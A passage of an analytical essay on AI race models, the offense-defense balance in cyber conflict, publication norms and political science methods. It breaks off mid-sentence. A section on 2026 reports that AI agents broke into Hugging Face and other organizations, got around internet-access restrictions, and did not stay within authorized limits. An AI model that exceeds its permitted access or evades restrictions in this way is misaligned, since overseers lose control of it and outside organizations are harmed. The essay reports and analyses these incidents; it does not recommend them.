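States can also wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds this choice, which neither of these models includes. Its two states begin with limited knowledge and have a fixed chance of learning more in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. At the highest level of knowledge, it can deploy without any danger. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

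A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a state that is behind will gamble by deploying immature technology. Suppose a disaster would do the state 1 unit of harm, losing would do it *e* units, and it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 49 percent chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying is 0.11 + 0.49*e*, which is less than the harm from waiting, *e*, if *e* is above about 0.22. A state that fears its rival is therefore more likely to gamble than one that merely dislikes it.

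*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, provided that enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance. A laggard that caught up could get the same performance from technology it understood better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard stays out of the race until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous.

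Armstrong and colleagues had found that leaders become less careful as their rivals get closer. The two results differ largely because nobody in their 2013 model gains knowledge by waiting. Whether a close American-Chinese race is especially dangerous therefore depends partly on how quickly developers learn to make powerful systems safe, which cannot be determined from either model.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a technology, which has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, because the most powerful version has a 20 percent chance. If researchers cut that 20 percent to 10, the state may switch to the powerful version and become five times as likely to cause a disaster. In one of their examples, both states always deploy the most powerful technology available once its risk falls below about 17 percent, so a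 small improvement that brings the risk below that level makes the race more dangerous overall. A large enough improvement still helps, as does any improvement to a technology that states would deploy anyway. The argument is a reason for caution about small improvements to systems still considered too dangerous to use, but a weak objection to safety research on AI systems that millions of people already use.

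Higher enmity never made the race safer in this model. Stafford and colleagues considered whether other countries could reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but thought it might be better to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the treaty under which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

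### A race without a finish line

All these models have a prize that ends the race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no such prize. The space race had an obvious end, the Moon landing, but two countries can keep improving their AI indefinitely. They also think that a leader often helps its rivals advance. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without revealing much about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

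Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades. A few countries have stayed ahead that long in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which require factories and practical knowledge that rivals can't easily copy. They doubt that an AI system that could improve itself would turn a short lead into a lasting one, because progress in most technologies eventually runs into diminishing returns and even such a system would need chips and electricity.

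Their argument weakens the case for racing, since a victory that lasts four months is worth less than a permanent one, but it doesn't show that developers have stopped racing. Companies can still rush to release each new model to win that year's customers, and governments can fear even a temporary military disadvantage. An endless contest might even be more dangerous, because competitors would be tempted to cut corners with every new system.

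Jeffrey Ding objects that the first country to invent a technology may not benefit most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of economic power as it spreads through an economy, which can take decades. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this largely to American industry's wide adoption of machine tools and the large number of ordinary engineers who knew how to use them. If AI is similar, governments would gain more from training workers and helping businesses adopt it than from being a few months ahead in developing the most advanced systems.

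Scharre's figures fit this view. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. Ding's evidence is strongest for this kind of slow economic change. It is less reassuring to a general who fears that a rival's AI will suddenly make nuclear submarines easy to find, or to someone who expects AI to take over AI research.

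Zwetsloot and Ding, both members of the Oxford group's circle, had already challenged the race narrative with Helen Toner, another AI policy researcher. Their article, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reviewed a 2018 book in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. Lee thought the main scientific breakthrough had already happened and that data and hard-working entrepreneurs would now matter more. The reviewers replied that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, was still advancing through a series of smaller discoveries, and that data about Chinese shoppers would be of little use to the Chinese military. They added that China's big technology plans often delivered less than they promised. For example, a semiconductor fund announced at $150 billion had invested only $12 billion in four years.

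The three reviewers thought exaggerated accounts of Chinese strength encouraged zero-sum thinking, in which anything that helps one country must hurt the other. Such thinking might lead countries to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. The reviewers still wanted the United States to compete by funding research and preventing the theft of technology. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in 2017 that China would be better at AI than the United States by 2025. American companies were still ahead in 2026, but DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that the reviewers may have been too skeptical about China's ability to catch up.

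### Haste, and the talk that encourages it

Scharre rejected the term "arms race" but still thought military competition in AI was dangerous. He had argued in "Killer Apps" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019) that countries should worry less about falling behind than about everyone rushing to deploy unsafe systems because they believe they are in a race. In his 2021 article, he also warned that countries could keep matching each other's machine speed in combat until commanders can't follow the fighting well enough to stop it. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, where prices sometimes collapse within minutes. Regulators can order exchanges to halt trading when this happens, but nobody has the authority to order two armies to stop fighting.

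Scharre's best-documented example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. This is strong evidence that armed forces will skip tests under pressure, but the pressure came from schedules and a funding deadline. Scharre mentions no foreign rival with a competing aircraft. If budgets alone can cause such haste, an agreement with China would remove only one cause of it.

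Dafoe warned that talk of a race could add to the pressure even if the race is largely imaginary, when he discussed Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world. *Killer Apps* opens with the remark to show how widespread the view had become. Emery-Xu, Dafoe's colleague Robert Trager and others quote it as a comment on military AI that sums up the belief in enormous rewards for the winner. They may be right that leaders hold this belief, but an offhand remark to students is poor evidence of it.

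The phrase "AI arms race" also became much more common. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted fewer than 300 Google results for it from before 2016 and more than 50,000 in late 2018. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces some of the Biden administration's later enthusiasm for the idea to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations. It names Schmidt and the research organizations RAND and CSET, both of which received money from Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. Open Philanthropy thus funded both researchers who warned about racing and organizations that, on this account, helped persuade Washington that it was in a race. Scholars adopted the idea too. RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by experts in AI, IR and national security, treats a race between the United States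 and China as a fact and predicts that it will intensify.

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI arms race can become self-fulfilling by setting off a security dilemma. The effect of such talk is hard to measure because the rivalry also has other causes. Researchers have used a survey experiment to test how arms-race messages affect the public, but a few officials and executives make the decisions that matter most.

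Some of those officials have said openly that they accept less safety in exchange for more speed. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and gave the race as his reason. His statement is more direct evidence for the basic assumption of the race models than any of the historical cases, although a speech doesn't show how carefully his department will test a particular weapon.

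### Racing and pausing in 2026

A policy change at Anthropic, a leading American developer, was a rough test of the theory in 2026. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped this pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its caution now depends on the size of its lead, much like that of the leader in the 2013 model.

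The same model suggests a reason for this besides self-interest. In the earlier example of teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, with *e* at 1, the leader's score falls to −0.2 if it promises complete safety, so its rival can win with a safety level of almost 0.7. The promise loses the leader the race but cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to about 30 percent. If there is also a third team with a capability of 0.5, the same promise leaves two evenly matched teams, which give up all their precautions to beat each other and make disaster certain. One careful developer can therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on its rivals. A company could use this argument sincerely or as an excuse, and readers can't tell which from its written policy.

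Yet both companies slowed some of their work later in the year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

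These pauses are good evidence against the strongest version of the race story, in which competition forces every developer to continue whatever happens. Neither company waited for a treaty or a promise from its rival. But most of the pauses were brief or partial, and they followed incidents that threatened the companies' own reputations and exposed them to investigations, so the companies had selfish reasons to stop. The pauses are weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a danger that fell mainly on other people, which is the kind of danger the race models describe.

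Competition also continued between the pauses. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, two days after identifying it as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. It restricted access to the most dangerous of these capabilities. Anthropic released a new model on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. This was a change of emphasis from January, when Babic and Wong (2026) wrote that Amodei stressed safety at home while encouraging talk of an arms race abroad, where he wanted export controls to slow China down. The two positions are compatible if he believes that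 American companies can risk slowing down only while China is well behind. But coordinated pacing could also protect the companies that are already ahead.

Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. This looks like the Stag Hunt, in which each side is willing to be careful if it expects the other to be. Admitting evaluators is also the easiest of the three steps, because it doesn't require a company to delay anything. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Donald Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes the international step harder.

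Evaluators could help each company trust that the other was keeping its promises, but they would need to confirm that a company was taking precautions without revealing how far its research had progressed. If the race is as decisive as Amodei's concern about pace implies, Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that two companies may take more risks once they learn how close they are to each other.

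## Does AI favor attack or defense?

A rival's lead in AI is more frightening if the rival could use it to attack. IR scholars study this danger using the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully rather than defend with the technology of the time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe included this balance in their account of structural risk because many of these scholars think that when attack is easy, even governments that want peace are more likely to fight.

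Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. A government that wants its neighbor's land then has a better chance of taking it, and if war seems likely, each side would rather attack first. Easy conquest also worsens the security dilemma, as Jervis had argued. But Fearon (1997), in the draft paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested that easy attack on land may make the outcome of a war less predictable, so that cautious leaders avoid starting one.

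### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics said the theory was of little use because nobody could measure the balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) replied that the critics had exaggerated the difficulty. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. They acknowledged that their approach might draw new criticism. Three issues later, the same journal published an exchange of letters titled "Taking Offense at Offense-Defense Theory".

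The question is hard to answer partly because scholars disagree about what counts as part of the offense-defense balance. Some include only technology, while others add geography or the way armies organize themselves. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, include everything that helps either side except the amount of arms. They give the example of German tanks in the Second World War, which helped an attacker less when they had to move at the speed of the infantry than when they were in independent divisions that could race ahead and encircle the enemy. On this definition, the balance can change without any new weapon, and governments may not find out until the war has started. The definition is also so broad that scholars could use "the balance" to mean whatever decided the last war. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*,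 was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists at all.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell, disputed many policymakers' view that cyberspace clearly favors attackers. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she compared the two sides by what each gains from an operation minus what it spends. She argued that this comparison makes sense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries, because so much depends on their goals and on how well they manage complicated technology. She attributed most failures of cyber defense to poor management.

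Her main case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Breaking into computers is often cheap, but damaging the centrifuges required detailed knowledge of how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in them. Little of that knowledge was on a computer, so the attackers needed expensive and risky espionage. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. She added that both sides valued the program far more than they spent on the operation, so a high cost may not deter a determined attacker.

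Slayton's approach suits cyber operations better than a single offense-defense balance for a whole era, but it makes comparison harder. She called the benefits of an operation "highly situational and subjective", so two analysts who agree on the costs but disagree about the benefits will reach different balances. If she is right, AI could favor attackers in stealing data and defenders in protecting machinery, and there would be no general answer to whether it favors attack or defense.

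### What happens when both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked more narrowly whether the attacker or the defender benefits if both double their investment.

They used a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success might mean territory captured or systems disrupted, and the investment might be money, weapons or skill. One of their two measures of the balance, which they called ratio-for-success, is

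*D* / (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*)

where *S*\* is the amount of success the attacker wants. A higher value means an easier attack. The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the ratio between the two investments and tracks how well the attacker does as both grow.

An older definition assumed that if $3 million of forces could beat $1 million of defenses, $6 million could beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe gave the example of a wall to show why this might be wrong. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a defender who pays for the other half gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible that France would have done better if both countries' resources had been doubled.

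In their invasion model, an attacker can try to break through a border at several points. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. Only so many troops can fight effectively in one place, so the attacker concentrates its forces at as many points as it can fill. In their main example, the border has ten points, each side can use at most 1 unit of force at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through.

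Suppose each side has 2 units. The defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units across the border in all. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is just enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

The cyber model is about zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software don't. Both sides search for flaws at random, and any flaw the defender finds is useless to the attacker. If the software has *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days, as long as neither side has found everything. The two models give these results when both sides invest the same amount and the software has ten flaws:

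| Investment by each side | Force that crosses the border | Zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. At low levels of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defense. As investment grows, the defender closes almost all of these gaps, so extra resources help the attacker little.

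### A program with ten flaws

An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so the chance of having at least one can matter more than the average number. A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this chance changes. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. The attack succeeds if the attacker has found a flaw that the defender missed. For any one flaw, the probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attack succeeds is

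1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

Better tools for both sides make the program much less safe until each side can find half the flaws, and safer after that. But the later gain in safety, shown in the second half of the table, depends on several assumptions.

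One assumption is that the program has few flaws and that nobody adds new ones. If the program had 100 flaws instead of ten, and each side found 99 percent of them, the attack would still succeed 63 percent of the time. A company that keeps releasing new code may never reach the lower rows of the table.

The illustration also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides find 99 percent of them, but the defender fixes in time only 90 percent of those it finds. The attack then succeeds 68 percent of the time instead of 9.5 percent. Patching a small share of flaws too late can therefore cancel most of the benefit of finding nearly all of them.

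Attackers benefit when the two sides find flaws independently of each other. If both sides used the same tool and it always found the same flaws, the attacker would never have one that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that highly optimized tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would help defenders even at low levels of investment.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered where else OD-scaling might occur. It requires that the defender can cover every route of attack, and that fully covering a route is enough to stop an attack along it. Missile defense probably fails the first condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles produce two hits on average and 100 produce 20, so larger stocks on both sides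 help the attacker. The ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might be able to form something like a wall, since they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought OD-scaling was plausible for drone swarms but far from certain.

The argument matters for AI because much of what AI does is give armies and hackers more of what they already have. Scholars usually ask whether a technology creates a new form of conflict or changes an existing one. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that scholars had neglected a third possibility, that the technology mainly lets both sides do more of the same. For software flaws, they thought automation would have an ambiguous effect in the short run but would decisively favor defense in the long run if defenders could find a large majority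 of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. They declined to say what this would mean for war, because scholars still disagreed about whether easy attack causes war.

### Does publishing research help attackers?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but held back the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news. It compared this to "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. Critics, also drawing on computer security, argued that malicious people could easily build such a model and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy it was.

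Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides had relied too much on the comparison. They applied the offense-defense balance to knowledge and asked whether publishing a piece of research would do more for attackers or defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the same thing anyway and whether they are skilled enough to use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply an idea but couldn't have come up with it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good solution exists and how easily it can spread.

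Software flaws do well on this test because a programmer can often fix one within weeks, and the fix reaches many computers automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher explained how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Instructions for enriching uranium do even worse on the test, since knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker.

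Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that much AI misuse was closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They relied on people recognizing each other by voice, a habit that can't be patched. Software that detects fake speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, and recognized that the other benefits of open science could outweigh the harm.

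They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Each researcher may be right, but if they all reason this way, the field publishes everything. They told researchers to ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This is a structural argument, even though the paper is about misuse and explicitly excludes structural risks such as military instability. By 2020 the group was using a concept from the study of war to advise computer scientists on what to publish.

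### Can easy attack leave states better off?

Bressler and colleagues went on to question the assumption that easy attack is bad for states. In their model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because both are safe at little cost. As attack becomes easier, each has to spend more on arms to deter the other. They do worst when attack is moderately easy, because deterrence is costly and any war is long. If attack becomes easier still, war is likely but tends to be short, and the states are somewhat better off again.

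A simplified example with invented numbers shows how war could be better than a peace that requires heavy military spending. Two states each produce 1 unit a year and must spend 0.4 of it on deterrence, which leaves each with 0.6. A quick war would give the winner both states' output and end its need for an army, but the damage would reduce that output by 0.4 a year. The winner would have 1.6 a year and the loser nothing, so with even odds each state can expect 0.8 from war. If deterrence cost only 0.1, peace would be worth 0.9 and neither state would want to fight.

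Bressler and colleagues illustrated this with the unification of Japan. For more than a century, warlords could seldom conquer and hold much territory, and the country remained in civil war. In the late sixteenth century, new weapons and better military organization made conquest easier, and three successive leaders united the country. A long peace under the Tokugawa shoguns followed.

The argument usefully corrects a theory that treats every advantage for attackers as a danger, but it offers little comfort about AI. The model measures the welfare of states before they know which of them will lose, and the loser's payoff after that is zero. The winner might also be a totalitarian state too secure to overthrow, which Dafoe's research agenda lists among the possible catastrophes. Cyberattacks don't bring even the benefit the model describes, because they can do a lot of damage without uniting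 two countries and ending their rivalry.

Bressler and colleagues also urged caution. They preferred a strong defensive advantage, or a voluntary federation, to unification by conquest. They warned that governments have often overestimated how well an attack would go. Germany expected a quick victory when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, as did Iraq when it invaded Iran in 1980, but both wars lasted years.

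### Cyber operations in 2025 and 2026

Software is the best place to check these ideas because AI has quickly become better at finding software flaws. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that human testers consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. By 2026, this was no longer true at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how its engineers used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in a single release. The engineers had not found any type of flaw that a person could discover but the model could not.

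Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. This fits the optimistic end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but we can't tell from the number of repaired flaws how many remain. An earlier Anthropic model had led to fixes for only 22 security flaws in Firefox, so a later model may find still more. Mozilla also acknowledged that programmers who rely on AI could produce code too complicated for people to understand, and that new flaws could then appear as fast as anyone can find them.

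Mozilla also had access to a model that Anthropic had restricted to a handful of organizations, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. In the ten-flaw illustration, if attackers find 99 percent of the flaws and such an organization finds 50 percent, the attack succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. AI could therefore make Firefox safer while making a slow adopter, such as a small hospital, less safe.

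Attackers can also learn from security fixes. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports Google's warning that criminals' AI systems were comparing software before and after an update to work out what the update had fixed. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then exposed. This weakens the assumption of prompt patching behind Shevlane and Dafoe's view that disclosure usually helps in computer security. In October 2026, security companies disclosed serious flaws they had found with the help of AI in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Hacking attempts then surged into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, although it was unclear whether the attackers used AI.

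Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought attackers had the advantage for now because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely. Two of the advantages of offense listed in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) may explain why: defense has to be reliable, and it involves more bureaucracy. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't risk an agent that might crash its own.

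Yet the predicted wave of attacks was slow to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software companies had been releasing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Google's warning came two months later and included its first known case of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws without human involvement. But Google's chief threat analyst said that attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, rather than using entirely new methods.

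Tests of AI models often measure how well the models can attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, such a test is evidence about *A*, but the balance also depends on *D* and on how the two interact, so the same test result is compatible with attacks becoming more or less successful. Suppose a test shows that attackers' chance of finding each of the ten flaws has risen from 10 to 90 percent. An attack that used to succeed 61 percent of the time is now almost certain to succeed if defenders still have a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw, but it succeeds only about 9 percent of the time if their chance has risen to 99 percent.

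Finding a way in is also only part of an attack, so a test that measures only how often a model gets in would miss other weaknesses. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten advanced models, and all of them broke into its test system, but at least half had trouble stealing passwords and moving between computers consistently. Another company, Horizon3, found that AI models fell for decoys such as fake passwords 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. Both companies sell security services, and developers may well train later models to recognize decoys. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that AI agents can also give themselves away with sudden bursts of activity.

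A better measure would compare how attackers and defenders fare over time. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes an attempt by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain to do this with figures that security companies already publish, sorted into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about threats and vulnerabilities, such as faster attacks and more patches. Data on consequences would better show which side was winning across the internet. But a government deciding whether to strike first would care about a few systems belonging to one rival, and it might learn very little about those from an average across the internet.

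## Why did the standards of political science fit the subject badly?

Scholars have argued for decades about how to measure the offense-defense balance, but they have had past wars to study. When political scientists took up advanced AI around 2016, they had no record of it to examine. Their discipline was also becoming stricter about what counts as evidence, especially in its leading journals and universities.

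### The credibility revolution

Causal inference means methods for showing that one thing caused another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether military service changes people's views on war. Comparing veterans with everyone else proves little, because people who enlist may have had different views to begin with. Older studies usually adjusted statistically for age, income and other differences, but researchers can't adjust for a difference they haven't measured. A draft lottery avoids this problem because it selects men at random, so those selected should otherwise resemble those who aren't. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

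Economists began to insist on experiments, natural experiments and similar designs in the early 1990s, and political scientists followed later. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 91,632 articles from 156 journals. Among quantitative papers that try to explain something, the share based on these designs rose from 15 percent in 2003 to 40 percent in 2023. In IR it reached 43 percent. These numbers are approximate, since the model agreed with human readers about a paper's design only 73 percent of the time.

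They also overstate the pressure on a typical IR scholar. Only 27 percent of IR papers in 2023 were quantitative, so at most about 12 percent used one of these designs. Scholars could still publish historical case studies and theory. But these designs spread furthest in the leading journals and universities, which were the hardest to ignore. In the 20 most influential journals, the new designs overtook the older statistical approach in 2016, the year the Yale group started. Authors at the highest-ranked universities used them in about half of their explanatory quantitative papers, compared with about 28 percent at universities ranked around 40th.

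Before he turned to AI, Dafoe had helped to raise this standard by developing tools for more transparent and credible causal inference. Torreblanca and colleagues cite a paper he co-wrote on placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. For example, if a draft lottery held in 1970 seems to have changed how men voted in 1968, the comparison is flawed.

### What an experiment on AI would need

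To test by experiment whether competition makes AI developers less careful, a researcher would have to decide at random which developers face rivals. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and they all compete with one another, so there is no comparison group. The structural framing makes this problem worse because it focuses on conditions such as a race, which changes every company's incentives at once. A researcher can't apply a race to half of the companies the way an engineer can test a new safety feature on half of a company's cars.

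Researchers also have no outcome to study, because advanced AI has not yet caused a war or a similar catastrophe. They can't use past cases to estimate when such AI is likely to arrive, either. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that nobody has observed machine intelligence emerge, and that we have no other civilizations from which to estimate how long it takes. The cause is also poorly defined, so researchers can't measure its effect. AI might surpass people only in one strategic field, such as cyber operations, or in everything. Dafoe said it was hard to understand what these possibilities would mean for the economy or for political order.

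Some older subjects have a similar problem. Critics of the credibility revolution complain that it leads scholars to neglect democratization and state formation, because nobody can randomize them. But scholars of democratization can at least compare dozens of countries that became democracies with others that didn't.

### "How will you be empirical about this?"

In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe recalled that somebody at Yale had asked him this question after he presented his work on AI. He had replied that it is hard to get data about the future, "but we try". He had given similar talks at political science workshops, and said that none of the doctoral students there thought the subject was crazy. The difficulty for them, he said, was that "the discipline doesn't entirely support work on the future."

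He gave Wiblin and Harris a similar account in 2018, saying that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the project was important and interesting, but that it clashed with the methods some branches of the discipline prefer. He believed that "the question should guide the research and not the method", and that people should look for their keys where they dropped them, not where the light is best. His report of support is believable but weak evidence, because it is easy to call a colleague's project important.

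Researchers who take on questions that established methods can't handle may not be able to tell when they have found the answer. Dafoe didn't think this was true of the whole subject. He said there was already "normal science to be done" in institutional design, diplomatic history, forecasting and other fields.

He also said that economists were ahead, and named Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones among those considering how advanced AI could affect growth and employment. Yet the credibility revolution began in economics, so strict standards for causal claims evidently don't have to stop scholars from exploring the future with mathematical models. IR has models too, such as Fearon's work on bargaining, but political scientists seldom try to predict anything. Torreblanca and colleagues found only 240 papers in two decades whose main goal was prediction.

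The standard need not exclude work on AI. Pepinsky (2025), a supporter of the movement, wrote in *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science* that scholars also learn from it not to make causal claims when no credible design supports them. His example was his own article on Malaysia's 2013 election, which showed that a district's ethnic makeup and area predicted its vote for the ruling coalition, without claiming to estimate a causal effect. By the same reasoning, a scholar could write about AI and war and label the predictions as forecasts, though a leading journal might not publish the work. *Theory before method* (2026), in the *International Political Science Review*, argues that the shift toward causal designs rests on a flawed premise and is marginalizing qualitative and observational research. That description fits the top journals better than the discipline as a whole,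 where more than half of papers in 2023 were still not quantitative.

### Most deaths in wars that haven't happened

In his 2017 talk, Dafoe used data on past wars to explain why scholars should care about events that are not in the data. Most wars are fairly small, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so someone who wants to reduce the harm from war should study the rare, enormous ones. Some of his colleagues, however, thought that democracy, capitalism and nuclear weapons had made war between great powers obsolete. Dafoe added that a future war could kill hundreds of millions of people, or even 6.5 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of this directly, but he thought that any extrapolation from past wars, unless it was extremely conservative, would put most of the expected harm in wars that kill a billion people or more.

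The extrapolation relies on a power law, in which the probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^−*α* above some minimum size. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that this fits the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 well. He estimated *α* at 1.53, using the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With this exponent, wars above a given size become about 30 percent as common when that size is multiplied by ten. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. If *α* were above 2, each increase would add fewer.

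With *α* at 1.53, the steps never stop adding more, so the expected number of deaths would be infinite. As Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, pointed out, this can't be right, because no war can kill more people than exist. The calculation therefore needs a ceiling. Expected deaths from wars of between *a* and *b* deaths are proportional to *b*^(2 − *α*) − *a*^(2 − *α*). With a ceiling of 8 billion, the share from wars that kill more than a billion is

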